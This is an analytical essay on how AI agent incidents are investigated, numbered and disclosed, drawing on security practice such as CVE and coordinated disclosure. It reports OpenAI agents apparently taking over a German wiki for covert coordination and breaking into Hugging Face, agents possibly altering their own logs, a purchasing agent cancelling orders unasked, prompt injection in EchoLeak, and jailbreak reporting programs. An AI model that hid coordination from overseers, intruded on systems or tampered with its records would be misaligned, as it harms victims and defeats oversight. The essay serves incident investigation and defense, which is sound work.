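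METR's count of the messages is among its better-supported findings because the investigators had a copy of the message board. Its account of the agents' motives and coordination is less certain because it depends more on passages that the analysis agents selected and summarized. METR warns that these summaries may exaggerate the coordination and describe the attacking agents' reasoning too charitably. Even so, the inquiry produced much better evidence than Hugging Face could have gathered alone.

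### Who may investigate

METR took part because OpenAI invited it, and it wanted companies to keep issuing such invitations. It acknowledges that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. METR accepted no payment for the work, but an investigator that needs a company's permission for the next inquiry is not fully independent of that company.

Hugging Face was the victim but had no comparable access to OpenAI's records. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them.

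Voluntary access can still produce useful evidence. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log incidents of misbehavior systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, ideally with independent researchers leading the investigations or at least reviewing them.

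Embedded evaluators, who already work inside a developer when an incident happens, could start investigating much sooner than people invited afterward. METR's first visit to OpenAI began 16 days after the Hugging Face intrusion ended. An embedded evaluator might have asked about the July 5 break-in before testing resumed.

Without legal authority, embedded evaluators would still depend on the developer's consent. The developer could end the arrangement and would probably want the right to remove confidential information from the evaluators' reports, as OpenAI had with METR's. A firm as small as the one that tuned the purchasing model might have no evaluators.

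Accident boards have stronger powers. The US National Transportation Safety Board can take custody of wreckage and compel people to provide records and testimony. It looks for the probable cause of an accident and does not decide who is liable. Airlines and manufacturers provide technical staff for its investigations, and US law keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages, which helps those companies be candid. A similar board for AI could obtain the retailers' traces, the tool provider's logs and the tuning firm's training records without needing the companies' permission.

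In 2022, the United States set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which brought officials and industry experts together to examine major cybersecurity incidents. The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025. A similar board for AI would need its powers and independence set out in law to avoid the same weaknesses.

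*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that the law should mandate an incident regime for AI, and groups frontier AI development with nuclear power and aviation as sectors that pose extreme risks to national security. GovAI recommends that the law require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses, which EU rules do not currently require. It also recommends specifying which data frontier developers must preserve.

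The duty to preserve data should come first, because a board that can demand logs can do little if a company has already deleted them. The duty would also have to extend beyond frontier developers to cover the purchasing agent, since retailers and the tool provider hold most of the evidence about it.

Aviation is an imperfect model for this. A board can investigate plane crashes individually, but it could not investigate each of 36,500 unwanted cancellations a year. It could, however, open one inquiry into the model the agents share. The board would also need help from engineers at AI companies, where much of the necessary expertise is. The board's powers would be most useful for severe incidents and failures that many deployers share, while companies could continue to investigate most of the rest themselves.

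Police and courts can also compel companies to hand over evidence, and California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in November 2026. But police look for crimes, and the parties to a lawsuit have good reason to disclose as little as possible. Neither process is designed to help other deployers quickly learn what went wrong.

### Trade secrets, privacy and security

AI companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access to traces. A model's reasoning can reveal how its developer trained it, which would help competitors. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that if companies have a duty to report incidents, someone could attack one just to make it disclose confidential information. Companies may also report fewer incidents if they expect investigators to expose their secrets.

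The usual response to concerns about trade secrets is to separate the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest different levels of detail for the public, for researchers reproducing an incident and for courts. The METR inquiry worked roughly this way. Its investigators read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI and published only selected parts. Trade secrets are therefore a good reason to limit publication, but a much weaker reason to refuse an investigation.

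Privacy is harder to protect because traces can include customers' messages, employees' names and business prices. European data protection law requires organizations to collect no more personal data than they need, but an investigator may not know which data is relevant until long after the event. Pustozerova and colleagues favor standard categories over free text in reports, and would make each category broad enough to include several incidents. A report could then leave out the shop's name and record only that an agent in the retail sector cancelled an order. But developers can learn less about the cause from broader categories.

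Publishing only totals would not fully solve this. A competitor that knew how the totals were calculated could submit false reports and use the changes in the totals to infer details of another organization's incident. A response team could reduce this risk by checking who sent each report before including it.

Detailed logs create security risks too. The list of 17 elements includes login tokens, which an intruder could steal from the logs and reuse. A company could instead record a fingerprint of each token, which investigators could match with other records but not use to log in. Agents may also alter their own logs, so the company should store a copy where the agent cannot change it and make any later change detectable. For example, a retailer could send each trace to a separate storage account that the agent can add to but not edit.

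These protections add cost and don't fully remove the conflict. An investigator may need an invoice that contains a retailer's confidential prices. In that case, the retailer could let the investigator examine it under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the feature that triggered the cancellation.

### Failures at small deployers

Most deployers would have far less evidence than OpenAI and Hugging Face. A small retailer may have no security staff or detailed logging, and may delete old records automatically. If it keeps traces for 30 days but notices a missing delivery after six weeks, the relevant trace will be gone.

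The retailer has little reason to keep and protect every trace for the sake of one bad cancellation every 50 days. This is a bigger obstacle than storage. If each trace contains 100 kilobytes of text, 200 tasks a day produce about 20 megabytes, or roughly 7 gigabytes a year, which an inexpensive computer can hold.

A single retailer has even less reason to pay for an investigation. At the earlier estimate of $500 per unwanted cancellation, suppliers lose about $50,000 a day in total. A $400,000 inquiry, equal to the value of METR's computing credits, would pay for itself if it ended the failure eight days sooner. But no retailer would spend that much on a problem that costs its own suppliers a few thousand dollars a year.

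Pooling evidence would make an inquiry much more practical. Even if only one retailer in ten kept complete traces, those retailers would together record about 10 unwanted cancellations a day, or 300 a month. An investigator could compare these with traces from successful tasks and might find that most of the failures involved the same kind of invoice. The framework maintainer could help by making its software save complete traces by default, so that retailers would have them even if they hadn't planned for an investigation.

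## Identifiers and databases for flaws and incidents

Investigators can pool traces from different retailers only if they recognize that the traces show the same failure. One supplier might call it a "phantom cancellation" and another a "purchasing sync error", so their complaints would look unrelated. Security teams had the same problem with vulnerabilities in the 1990s and largely solved it with a shared, numbered list.

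### One vulnerability, three names

In the late 1990s, the research organization MITRE protected its own network with security tools from several companies, and its staff wanted to combine the results. Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, explain that this was hard because different sources gave the same weakness different names. For example, a weakness discovered in 1991 let outsiders guess their way into files shared through a system called NFS. One company's database called it "nfs-guess", and another company's scanner called it "NFS file handle guessing check". CERT/CC covered it, along with other weaknesses, in an advisory titled "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read the descriptions and know the subject well to recognize that all three covered the same weakness.

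Nobody could say how many weaknesses NFS had. The scanner ran 13 tests for NFS weaknesses and cited the same six CERT advisories for every test. One database returned 20 entries on NFS, and another returned 4.

A company with 20 tools would need 190 mappings to translate vulnerability names between every pair of tools, but only 20 to translate each tool's names into a shared list. Mann and Christey proposed such a list, which gave each vulnerability a unique name and just enough description to tell it apart from the others. Other researchers were still arguing over how to classify vulnerabilities, but Mann and Christey pointed out that chemists had a list of 33 elements some 80 years before Mendeleev arranged the elements into the periodic table.

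Mann and Christey expected that entries in different databases would often not match exactly, so they defined three relations. Two entries are equal if they refer to the same vulnerability. One subsumes the other if it includes that vulnerability and others, as the CERT advisory did. They intersect if they share only some characteristics. Mann and Christey also suggested that the list might need a neutral authority, because companies had commercial interests in their own databases.

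MITRE launched the list, CVE, in September 1999. *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (Route Fifty, 2000) reports that security companies immediately announced compatible products. Others hesitated, including Marcus Ranum, whose team made a security monitoring tool. *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy* (Doty, 1999) quotes him from a mailing list as expecting to wait for strong customer demand before adopting the names, because doing so would mean adding more than 500 entries to CVE.

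### How a vulnerability gets a number

A CVE number consists of a year and a serial number, as in CVE-2025-32711. Organizations called numbering authorities assign the numbers. They include software companies, open-source projects, national response teams and firms that run bug bounties. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since August 25, set out how they assign numbers.

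Suppose a researcher finds a weakness in a photo-editing app whose maker is a numbering authority. The maker gets the first chance to assign a number. If the weakness is already public and the maker refuses or fails to answer within 72 hours, a supervising organization decides whether the weakness is a vulnerability and, if so, has another authority number it.

To qualify, a weakness must be something a person could exploit to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data. Conditions or behaviors that allow someone to violate a security policy also qualify. A problem with no security impact normally gets no number.

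The authority then has to decide how many vulnerabilities to count. The CVE Program's *CVE Counting* (2016) proposed replacing an older test, based on the type of vulnerability, with one based on whether the maker could fix each problem independently. The current rules use the newer test. If the photo app has two bugs and the second occurs only because of the first, they get one number. If ten apps contain the same faulty image library, they share one number, but if ten companies each made the same mistake in their own code, the mistakes get ten separate numbers.

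Every CVE record must identify at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type of weakness, describe it and link to a public source. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), run by NIST, has traditionally added further details. Cattell and Ghosh (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI*, list three:

- a standard product name, which lets a company's software check automatically whether the company uses the product
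- a category from a shared list of weaknesses, which helps people understand the cause
- a severity score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS)

CVSS scores run from 0 to 10. Part of the score depends on how easy an attack is, including whether the attacker can work over the internet, needs a password or needs the victim to click on something. The rest depends on how much the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. The CVE list was useful for several years before classifying and scoring its entries became standard in the mid-2000s.

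### Backlogs and a funding scare

The NVD fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. It added details to nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but submissions had risen 263 percent since 2020. NIST (2026) announced in April that it would stop trying to analyze every entry and would instead prioritize those with the greatest potential for widespread harm. It moved the backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one, so in many cases the only score will come from the company that made the product.

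Much of the growth comes from people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new CVEs for 2026 by November 13. Another counter, CVE.ICU, recorded 48,150 for all of 2025 and had reached only 97,664 for 2026 by the next morning, so trackers of the same list can disagree. Both 2026 counts already exceed the full-year forecast of 96,000 cited in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026). VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit only about 1.4 percent of vulnerabilities, a share that has stayed stable. This supports NIST's decision to set priorities, as long as it can predict which vulnerabilities matter.

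CVE has also had funding trouble. MITRE runs the program under a contract with CISA, and in April 2025 it warned that the contract was about to expire. CISA extended it for 11 months at the last minute, but by then security teams around the world had seen that their common list depended on a single agency's contract.

Some organizations began building alternatives to CVE. Luxembourg's response team started GCVE, which lets participating organizations assign numbers without a central authority. In May 2025 the European Union's cybersecurity agency opened its own vulnerability database, which EU law already required before the scare. Both systems can link their entries to CVE numbers. Without those links, defenders would again have to work out whether entries in different lists described the same vulnerability.

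In the United States, supporters planned to use the annual defense bill to write CISA's role in the CVE program into law (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program*). Officials later warned that rigid rules could make it harder for the program to adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*). In September, CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. Tom Alrich, who works on product identifiers, said the plan ignores the biggest problem, which is that a large and growing share of new records has no product name that software can read (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*).

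### CVE numbers for AI agents

CVE already covers some weaknesses in agents. Its rules forbid the authorities that assign CVE numbers from refusing one solely because the product uses AI. Pustozerova and colleagues list four examples, all in products from Microsoft or its subsidiary GitHub. The best known is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email and documents. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot might later follow them and leak private data.

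EchoLeak was new in some ways, but it fits the list well. An attacker could exploit it, and it affected a named product from a known vendor. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers, and customers did not have to do anything. The product's version was also easy to establish because Microsoft runs the service and could change it for everyone. CVE has a special tag for products that exist only as hosted services.

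Two older cases show where the CVE system fits AI flaws less well. Cattell and Ghosh describe an email filter from Proofpoint that revealed too much about how it scored messages, which helped outsiders copy the model. The flaw received a CVE number, and Proofpoint fixed it by revealing less, without changing how the model judged messages. Researchers also found a way to get malicious files past Cylance's malware detector because its model misjudged them. CERT/CC published a note about this weakness, which lay in the model's judgment itself, but it received no CVE number.

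### Counting the purchasing agent's failures

The purchasing agent's unwanted cancellations would probably not qualify for a CVE identifier, because there is no attacker and each retailer gave the agent permission to cancel orders.

However, one argument for including them is that an unwanted cancellation makes the retailer's order records wrong, which harms their integrity. If the retailer has a written policy that agents may cancel orders only at a person's request, the agent has also violated that policy, and the definition of a vulnerability includes the word "behaviors". A numbering authority could reply that this is a business policy, not a security policy. Under the rules, an authority that cannot reach a clear decision should assign a number, and it should accept a supplier's own judgment that its product has a vulnerability. The tuning firm could therefore probably get a number,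 but it has little reason to ask for one.

If an authority accepts the case, it has to decide whether to count one flaw in the model, one per tuned version or one per deployment. Counting deployments would be wrong, since the 5,000 retailers run copies of the same product. Now suppose ten more firms have tuned the same open-weight model for purchasing, and their agents cancel orders too. Whether to count one flaw in the model or one per tuned version would depend on what causes the cancellations.

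| Cause of the cancellations | CVE numbers | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fault in the original model, which all 11 tuned versions inherited | 1 | The products share the faulty part |
| A separate mistake in each firm's tuning | 11 | Each firm can fix its own version independently |
| Products that let the model cancel orders without confirmation, when it would be safe with confirmation | 1 for each such product | A safe way to use the model exists |
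| One retailer's unusual instructions | Usually 0 | An authorized user's own changes caused the problem |

At first, nobody will know which row applies, and the rules for uncertain cases conflict. An authority should assign one identifier if it cannot tell whether two problems have independent fixes, but two if it cannot tell whether two products share the faulty code. With ordinary software, an engineer can usually check by comparing the code. Models are harder to compare because tuning can change every parameter slightly, so two tuned models might have almost no identical parameter values and still have inherited the same flaw.

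The most practical starting point would be to assign one number to each tuned version. A retailer can find out which version it runs, and the tuning firm can replace it. If investigators later trace the behavior to the original model, they can merge the entries, as CVE's rules already allow. Assigning a single number to the whole model family would warn more people immediately, but it would also implicate firms whose versions might be fine. Each version's record could instead include the original model's name and a note that the other versions need testing.

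Version numbers only help if people can check them. A retailer that has downloaded a model can compute the file's digital fingerprint and compare it with the one in the record. This fails if the retailer has compressed the model to run on a cheaper computer, because compression changes the fingerprint. Hosted models are even harder to check. Cattell and Ghosh note that users often cannot see which version they are using, and that outsiders cannot reproduce a problem once the developer has changed the model.

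### Reproducing a failure that happens occasionally

When a researcher reports an ordinary vulnerability, the vendor can usually tell whether the attack works by following the researcher's steps. The purchasing agent would pass a test like that almost every time. A supplier's complaint about one cancellation would not show much either, because everybody expects AI models to make some mistakes. Cattell and Ghosh compare this to a spam filter, whose maker learns very little from one missed message but would want to hear about a method that reliably gets spam through.

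A report on the purchasing agent would therefore have to give a failure rate. It should describe the tasks, model version, instructions and tools, and say how many times the testers ran the agent and how often it failed. If they ran 100,000 tasks and saw 10 unwanted cancellations, the true rate would probably be between about 0.5 and 1.8 per 10,000. Another team could repeat the test and check whether its result was compatible. At five cents a task, each test would cost $5,000, more than most people would spend to check a stranger's report.

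A flaw is much easier to test for when it has a known trigger, such as an invoice that makes the agent cancel the order in 60 percent of runs. A vendor that tried such an invoice ten times would have only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing no cancellations. Triggers also help with counting distinct flaws. If the same invoices cause cancellations in two tuned versions, and removing them stops the cancellations in both, the two versions probably have the same flaw, even if their overall failure rates differ.

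Someone must still decide what rate is too high. Cattell and Ghosh observe that some errors are unacceptable even once, while others matter only when they form a pattern across a lot of data. They also warn that a vendor could reject a valid report by claiming that its model is operating within normal limits, and outsiders might be unable to check. They propose using model cards, which are short public documents about a model, to state its scope and intended behavior, and having an adjudication process settle disputes. For example, if the tuning firm promised in its model card no more than one unrequested cancellation per million tasks, 10 in 100,000 would break the promise. The firm might respond by promising less, but retailers could then at least compare it with its competitors.

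CVSS would be a poor guide to severity here. It is based partly on how an attacker would reach the flaw and whether they would need a password, which makes no sense when there is no attacker. It also doesn't measure how many copies of the agent are running. A cancelled order is trivial for one retailer, but across all 5,000 retailers such cancellations cost suppliers $50,000 a day. A useful score would combine the failure rate, the number of tasks and the harm per failure, and would need updating as more retailers adopted the agent. It would often be a rough estimate, because developers cannot count the users of an open-weight model precisely.

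### Lists built for AI

Several organizations already keep lists of AI problems, but they count different things. The AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* page records the German wiki incident of 2026 as a single event, Incident 1668, and groups three reports under it. Separate fields record who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed, which suits agents with several owners. The entry lists OpenAI as both developer and deployer.

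Automation lets the OECD's monitor cover many events quickly. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that seem to describe the same event. The monitor uses these groups to detect AI incidents and hazards (events that could lead to harm). In June 2025 it had more than 4,500 entries, while the AI Incident Database had more than 1,000, according to a comparison of nine collections by Bieringer and colleagues.

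The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) records weaknesses and failures in AI systems, including both ethical and security problems. It had only 53 entries in the same comparison. Organizations also exchange anonymized reports through MITRE's AI incident sharing project, which Bieringer and colleagues identify as the only one of these efforts devoted to reporting AI security incidents.

| List | What one entry represents | Where entries come from | Likely result for the purchasing agent |
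|---|---|---|---|
| CVE | A vulnerability in a product | Numbering authorities | Probably no entry |
| AI Incident Database | A harmful event | Mostly press reports, grouped by editors | One entry, if the press covered it |
| OECD monitor | A group of news articles about an event | Automated news monitoring | One or more entries, if the press covered it |
| AVID | A weakness or failure in an AI system | Research papers and press reports | One entry, if someone published a demonstration |
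| MITRE's AI incident sharing | A security incident involving AI | Organizations' own reports | Probably no entry without a suspected attack |

The purchasing agent could go unrecorded in all five. Newspapers rarely report a missing stock order, and the retailers have no reason to publish research. The lists that depend on the press are better at recording unusual events, such as agents taking over a wiki, than small everyday failures. Estimates of how often agents misbehave based on these lists would mostly reflect what journalists find interesting.

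### Three entries for one wiki

The wiki incident also shows that the naming problem of the 1990s can return. In early September 2026, the OECD's monitor had at least three entries for the incident, each with an AI-written summary labeled as such.

| Entry | Date given | Number of posts | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* | Starting May 2023 | More than 15,000 edits | Lists the general public as affected |
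| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* | Spring 2024 | More than 15,000 edits | Lists the general public as affected |
| OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* | None | More than 18,000 messages | Lists businesses as affected, and includes the attack on Hugging Face |

The posts on the German wiki began on May 24, 2026, as the AI Incident Database records, so the first two OECD entries have the wrong year. In Mann and Christey's terms, these two entries are equal because they describe the same event, and the third subsumes them because it also covers the Hugging Face break-in.

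A researcher who searched for 2026 incidents by the dates in the summaries would miss the first two entries, and one who counted entries would find three incidents where the AI Incident Database lists one. Correcting either error would require reading the entries and knowing what happened, much as MITRE's staff had to do with NFS in 1999.

One plausible cause is that news articles often leave out the year or use relative dates. For instance, Benton (2026) wrote in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* that researchers had discovered the attack "last week". A person reading the article in September would know roughly when that was, but a language model summarizing it might guess the wrong year. Different outlets also emphasized different parts of the story, which could have led the software to group their articles separately.

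Three entries are too few to show how common such errors are, and an automated monitor can record many events that volunteer editors would never get to. But duplicates are most likely when many outlets cover an event, so they could make widely reported kinds of incident seem more frequent than they are. Pustozerova and colleagues use totals from the OECD monitor to chart the growth of AI incidents. The monitor would be more reliable for this purpose if a person checked the dates and merged the duplicates for its most prominent events.

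### A list for behavioral failures

For behavioral failures, a list should number flaws and incidents separately and link them. The purchasing agent's habit in one tuned version would be a flaw, and each cancelled order would be an incident. Suppliers could report incidents before anyone knew the cause, and investigators could link them to the flaw later. If investigators found that a planted instruction had caused a cancellation, they could move that incident to a different entry and keep the original report.

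A flaw record could start small, as CVE records did, with a number, a description, the affected model version and evidence that the failure recurs. The trigger, failure rate and repair could be added later. Bieringer and colleagues report that the OECD's framework for incident reports has 29 fields, none of them about attackers. The OECD's article on safety and security incidents suggests extra fields that apply only when security is involved. This would suit reports about agents, because a supplier should not have to describe an attacker to report that an agent wrongly cancelled an order.

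CVE could host such a list, but a separate one with links to CVE seems more sensible. CVE has numbering authorities in many countries and a procedure for disputes, and its rules require the program to consider changes if a consensus develops around problems that resemble vulnerabilities. But its users expect each entry to describe something an attacker could exploit, and the NVD already cannot analyze everything it receives. Checking a claim about failure rates also takes more work than checking most bugs. AVID could host the separate list because it already accepts failures that involve no attacker, though its 53 entries in 2025 suggest it would need far more staff and money.

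The list's operator could adopt CVE's arrangement for reluctant vendors. The tuning firm would have 72 hours to number the flaw itself, and after that a neutral body would decide. Three days is enough to assign a number but not to find the cause, so the first entry might record only that version 2.1 of the firm's purchasing model sometimes cancels orders without being asked. A supplier or retailer that saw the same behavior could then cite the number in its complaint.

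## Outside researchers and disclosure deadlines

Once the purchasing agent's flaw has an identifying number, whoever found it has to decide what to tell the public and how long to give the tuning firm to fix it first. Security researchers and software companies argued over the same questions for most of the 1990s. They largely settled on coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and publishes once the flaw is fixed or an agreed deadline passes.

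### From secrecy to 45 days

In the early 1990s, someone who found a weakness in commercial software usually reported it to the vendor or CERT/CC and then heard little back. CERT/CC generally kept reports secret until the vendor had a fix, and its advisories gave few details. This kept useful information from attackers, but vendors had no deadline, and some left known weaknesses unfixed for months or years.

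In November 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a public mailing list where people described security weaknesses in detail, often with working attack code. Supporters of this practice, known as full disclosure, argued that intruders already traded this information privately and that administrators needed it to defend their machines. Publication also embarrassed vendors into fixing the weaknesses, but until they did, anyone who read the list could use the attacks.

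A researcher known as Rain Forest Puppy proposed a compromise, RFPolicy, in 2000. Its second version gave the vendor five working days to reply to the finder. The finder would delay publishing as long as the vendor stayed in touch and made an honest effort, but could publish if the vendor went silent.

In *New CERT/CC Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, Hernan (2000) told Bugtraq's readers that from October 9 CERT/CC would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a fix existed. It could publish sooner if attackers were already using the vulnerability, or later if the fix required changing a technical standard. According to Government Technology, CERT/CC would still withhold attack code. CERT/CC's current *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps the 45-day deadline.

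An international standard, ISO/IEC 29147, followed in 2014. It covers how vendors should receive reports, deal with finders and publish advisories, but leaves the deadline to the parties. By December 2027, EU law will require makers of many digital products to have and enforce a coordinated disclosure policy, according to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*.

### Google's 90 days

In 2014, Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for serious vulnerabilities in widely used products. Project Zero (2019) explains that its researchers had previously let vendors set the timetable for more than a decade. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore gave vendors 90 days to fix each vulnerability. By July 2025, vendors had fixed 95.5 percent of 2,131 vulnerabilities in time.

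An unknown researcher might not get the same results as Google's Project Zero. Google's reports attract attention, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors fix the bugs it reports before bugs that have no deadline. Still, the team saw one vendor respond 40 percent faster over seven years.

Google's Project Zero has changed its disclosure rules several times. According to MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015), Google added a grace period after publishing Apple and Microsoft flaws that the companies had not fixed in time. Security Magazine reports that the 2020 rule was meant to encourage more thorough fixes and get more users to install them. A 2021 change tied publication to the date of the fix, to give users time to install it (Willis, 2021).

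| Date | Project Zero's rule |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Publish after 90 days, or sooner if the vendor releases a fix |
| 2015 | Allow up to 14 more days if the vendor has scheduled a fix |
| 2020 | Wait the full 90 days even if the fix comes early |
| 2021 | Publish 30 days after a fix that meets the deadline |
| 2025 | Also announce within about a week that a report exists, without technical details |
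| November 2026 | Publish at 90 days whether or not a fix exists, falling to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 |

AI prompted the latest change. Silvanovich (2026) argues in *Policy and Disclosure* that attackers are now more likely to find the same bug independently and can work out how to exploit it almost as soon as they see the fix. Waiting 30 days after a fix therefore gives users a false sense of secrecy. Project Zero also finds several vulnerabilities a week in products where it once found a few a year, too many to negotiate over one by one.

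Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a similar change for bugs the company finds in other people's software. From January 2027, Anthropic will give vendors 30 days for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, instead of 90. It will negotiate longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as software that runs critical infrastructure.

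### Bounties and legal protection

Some vendors pay for reports. Netscape offered rewards for bugs in its web browser in 1995, and these bug bounties became common in the 2010s. They give researchers a reason to report privately. But the vendor decides which bugs qualify, and it may require a confidentiality agreement. If the agreement has no end date, a researcher who signs it can no longer threaten to publish.

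Researchers also risk legal trouble, because testing someone else's system can look like a break-in. Many vendors offer a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the vendor's rules. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. A 2016 French law protects people who report a vulnerability in good faith, if they report it only to the national cybersecurity agency.

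These protections may not cover someone who studies an agent's behavior without looking for a security weakness. A researcher who had the purchasing model could test it on their own computer with invented orders and would need little protection. Testing it through the live tool server could cancel real orders. The tool provider could promise not to sue, but it could not promise that the suppliers wouldn't.

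### Why a deadline works

Suppose a researcher reports a weakness in a photo-editing app on March 1 and says that the details will be public on May 30. The app's maker knows that attackers will then be able to use the details, and that customers will learn it had three months' warning. Its engineers can correct the code in a week, and most phones will install the update automatically, so fixing the app is much less trouble for the company than missing the deadline.

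A disclosure deadline works only if the finder can publish something people will believe, the vendor can fix the flaw, and users can install the fix. Any of these conditions could fail in the case of the purchasing agent.

The supplier would struggle to publish anything convincing, since one cancelled order proves little and the retailers hold the traces. Even with good evidence, the threat of publication would be weaker than usual. Publishing an ordinary vulnerability exposes the vendor's customers to attack, whereas publishing the purchasing agent's failure rate would mainly hurt the tuning firm's reputation. But the supplier would also have much less reason to wait. If no attacker can use the information, 90 days of secrecy protects nobody, and in that time the agents would cancel another 9,000 orders, costing suppliers about $4.5 million.

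This changes when the trigger is known. For example, if a particular feature of an invoice makes the agent cancel the order, a dishonest supplier could forge invoices with that feature to get a competitor's orders cancelled. The behavioral failure would then also be a vulnerability, and it would make sense to keep the trigger secret for a while.

If the evidence is good but the tuning firm does not know how to correct the model, a deadline for the repair would accomplish little. Silvanovich says vendors told Project Zero that some companies may stop trying if a deadline is impossible to meet. It would be better to set deadlines for things the firm can do, such as confirming the failure within a week and warning retailers within two. The tool provider could have a similar deadline for adding a confirmation step.

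Project Zero is moving in this direction for ordinary software. It will no longer base its publication date on whether a bug counts as fixed, partly because vendors are trying other ways to protect users, such as temporarily disabling the affected code.

Finally, some retailers may not install the firm's corrected model. Their copies would keep cancelling orders, and publishing the trigger then would make those copies easy to attack.

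Willis (2025) describes an earlier delay, in which a component's maker has a fix but the companies that build products from the component have not passed the fix on. Tuned models could add to this delay. If the fault lay in the original open-weight model and its developer released a corrected version, the tuning firm would still have to repeat its own training before retailers benefited.

### What AI vendors accept

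A researcher with good evidence also needs a company that will accept the report. In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) studied 264 companies that sell AI products. They took the names from lists kept by Gartner, a market research firm, to exclude companies that merely advertise AI. They searched security.txt files, bug bounty platforms and the web for each company's disclosure policy, and used archived copies to see how the policies had changed.

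They found that 96 companies, or 36 percent, had no reporting channel. Only 48, or 18 percent, mentioned AI flaws, and 7 of those refused all reports about them. Most of the others had a channel but said nothing about AI. Such a company may still accept a report, as the coding company Cursor has done.

The table shows how the policies treated some common types of flaw. Each share covers only the policies that mention that type.

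| Type of flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper access to data | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Copying a model through its answers | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection (planted instructions) | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

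Only one of the seven policies accepts reports of hallucinations, so one more would double the share. Despite the small sample, it is clear enough that companies readily accept reports of flaws that resemble ordinary security problems and often reject reports about what a model says.

Companies gave several reasons for rejecting reports. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Meta excluded problems that testers could not reproduce consistently, and OpenAI said that model safety issues are not bugs it can fix directly. Google's reason would not apply to the purchasing agent, which harms outsiders. Meta's rule could exclude a report about the agent immediately, because the failure is so rare.

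The wording of a report could determine whether a disclosure policy covers it. All eight policies that mention authorization flaws accept them, and Piao and colleagues count unauthorized actions as authorization flaws. A retailer could describe the cancellation as an unauthorized action. The tuning firm could answer that the retailer had authorized the agent to cancel orders, and call the problem a harmful output or a hallucination.

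The study also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database. Of the incidents involving companies in the sample, 26 percent concerned discrimination or toxic content, and 25 percent concerned safety failures and limitations of AI systems. Many policies exclude such problems. The percentages may partly reflect what journalists choose to cover, but the exclusions suggest that companies are least willing to accept reports of some of the most visible failures.

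Gartner's lists mostly leave out smaller companies that build on other firms' models, and the situation could be worse among them. The tuning firm is probably one of these companies. On the other hand, the study's data ends in August 2025, and more than 15 companies had updated their AI rules in that year alone.

### Programs for jailbreaks

As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026). Both offered bounties for jailbreaks that got a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers had to be admitted to the program and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred them from discussing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company had fixed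 it.

Researchers without access to such a program may get no useful response. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Anthropic's newer program has much more open terms. It covers jailbreaks that get the company's Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks, and it pays no rewards. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and they can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

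Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome these terms but criticize the program as narrow because weapons jailbreaks remain under the restrictive rules. They attribute the difference to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly cut off access to Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities days after launch. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers, so he has direct experience of these arrangements and an interest in improving them.

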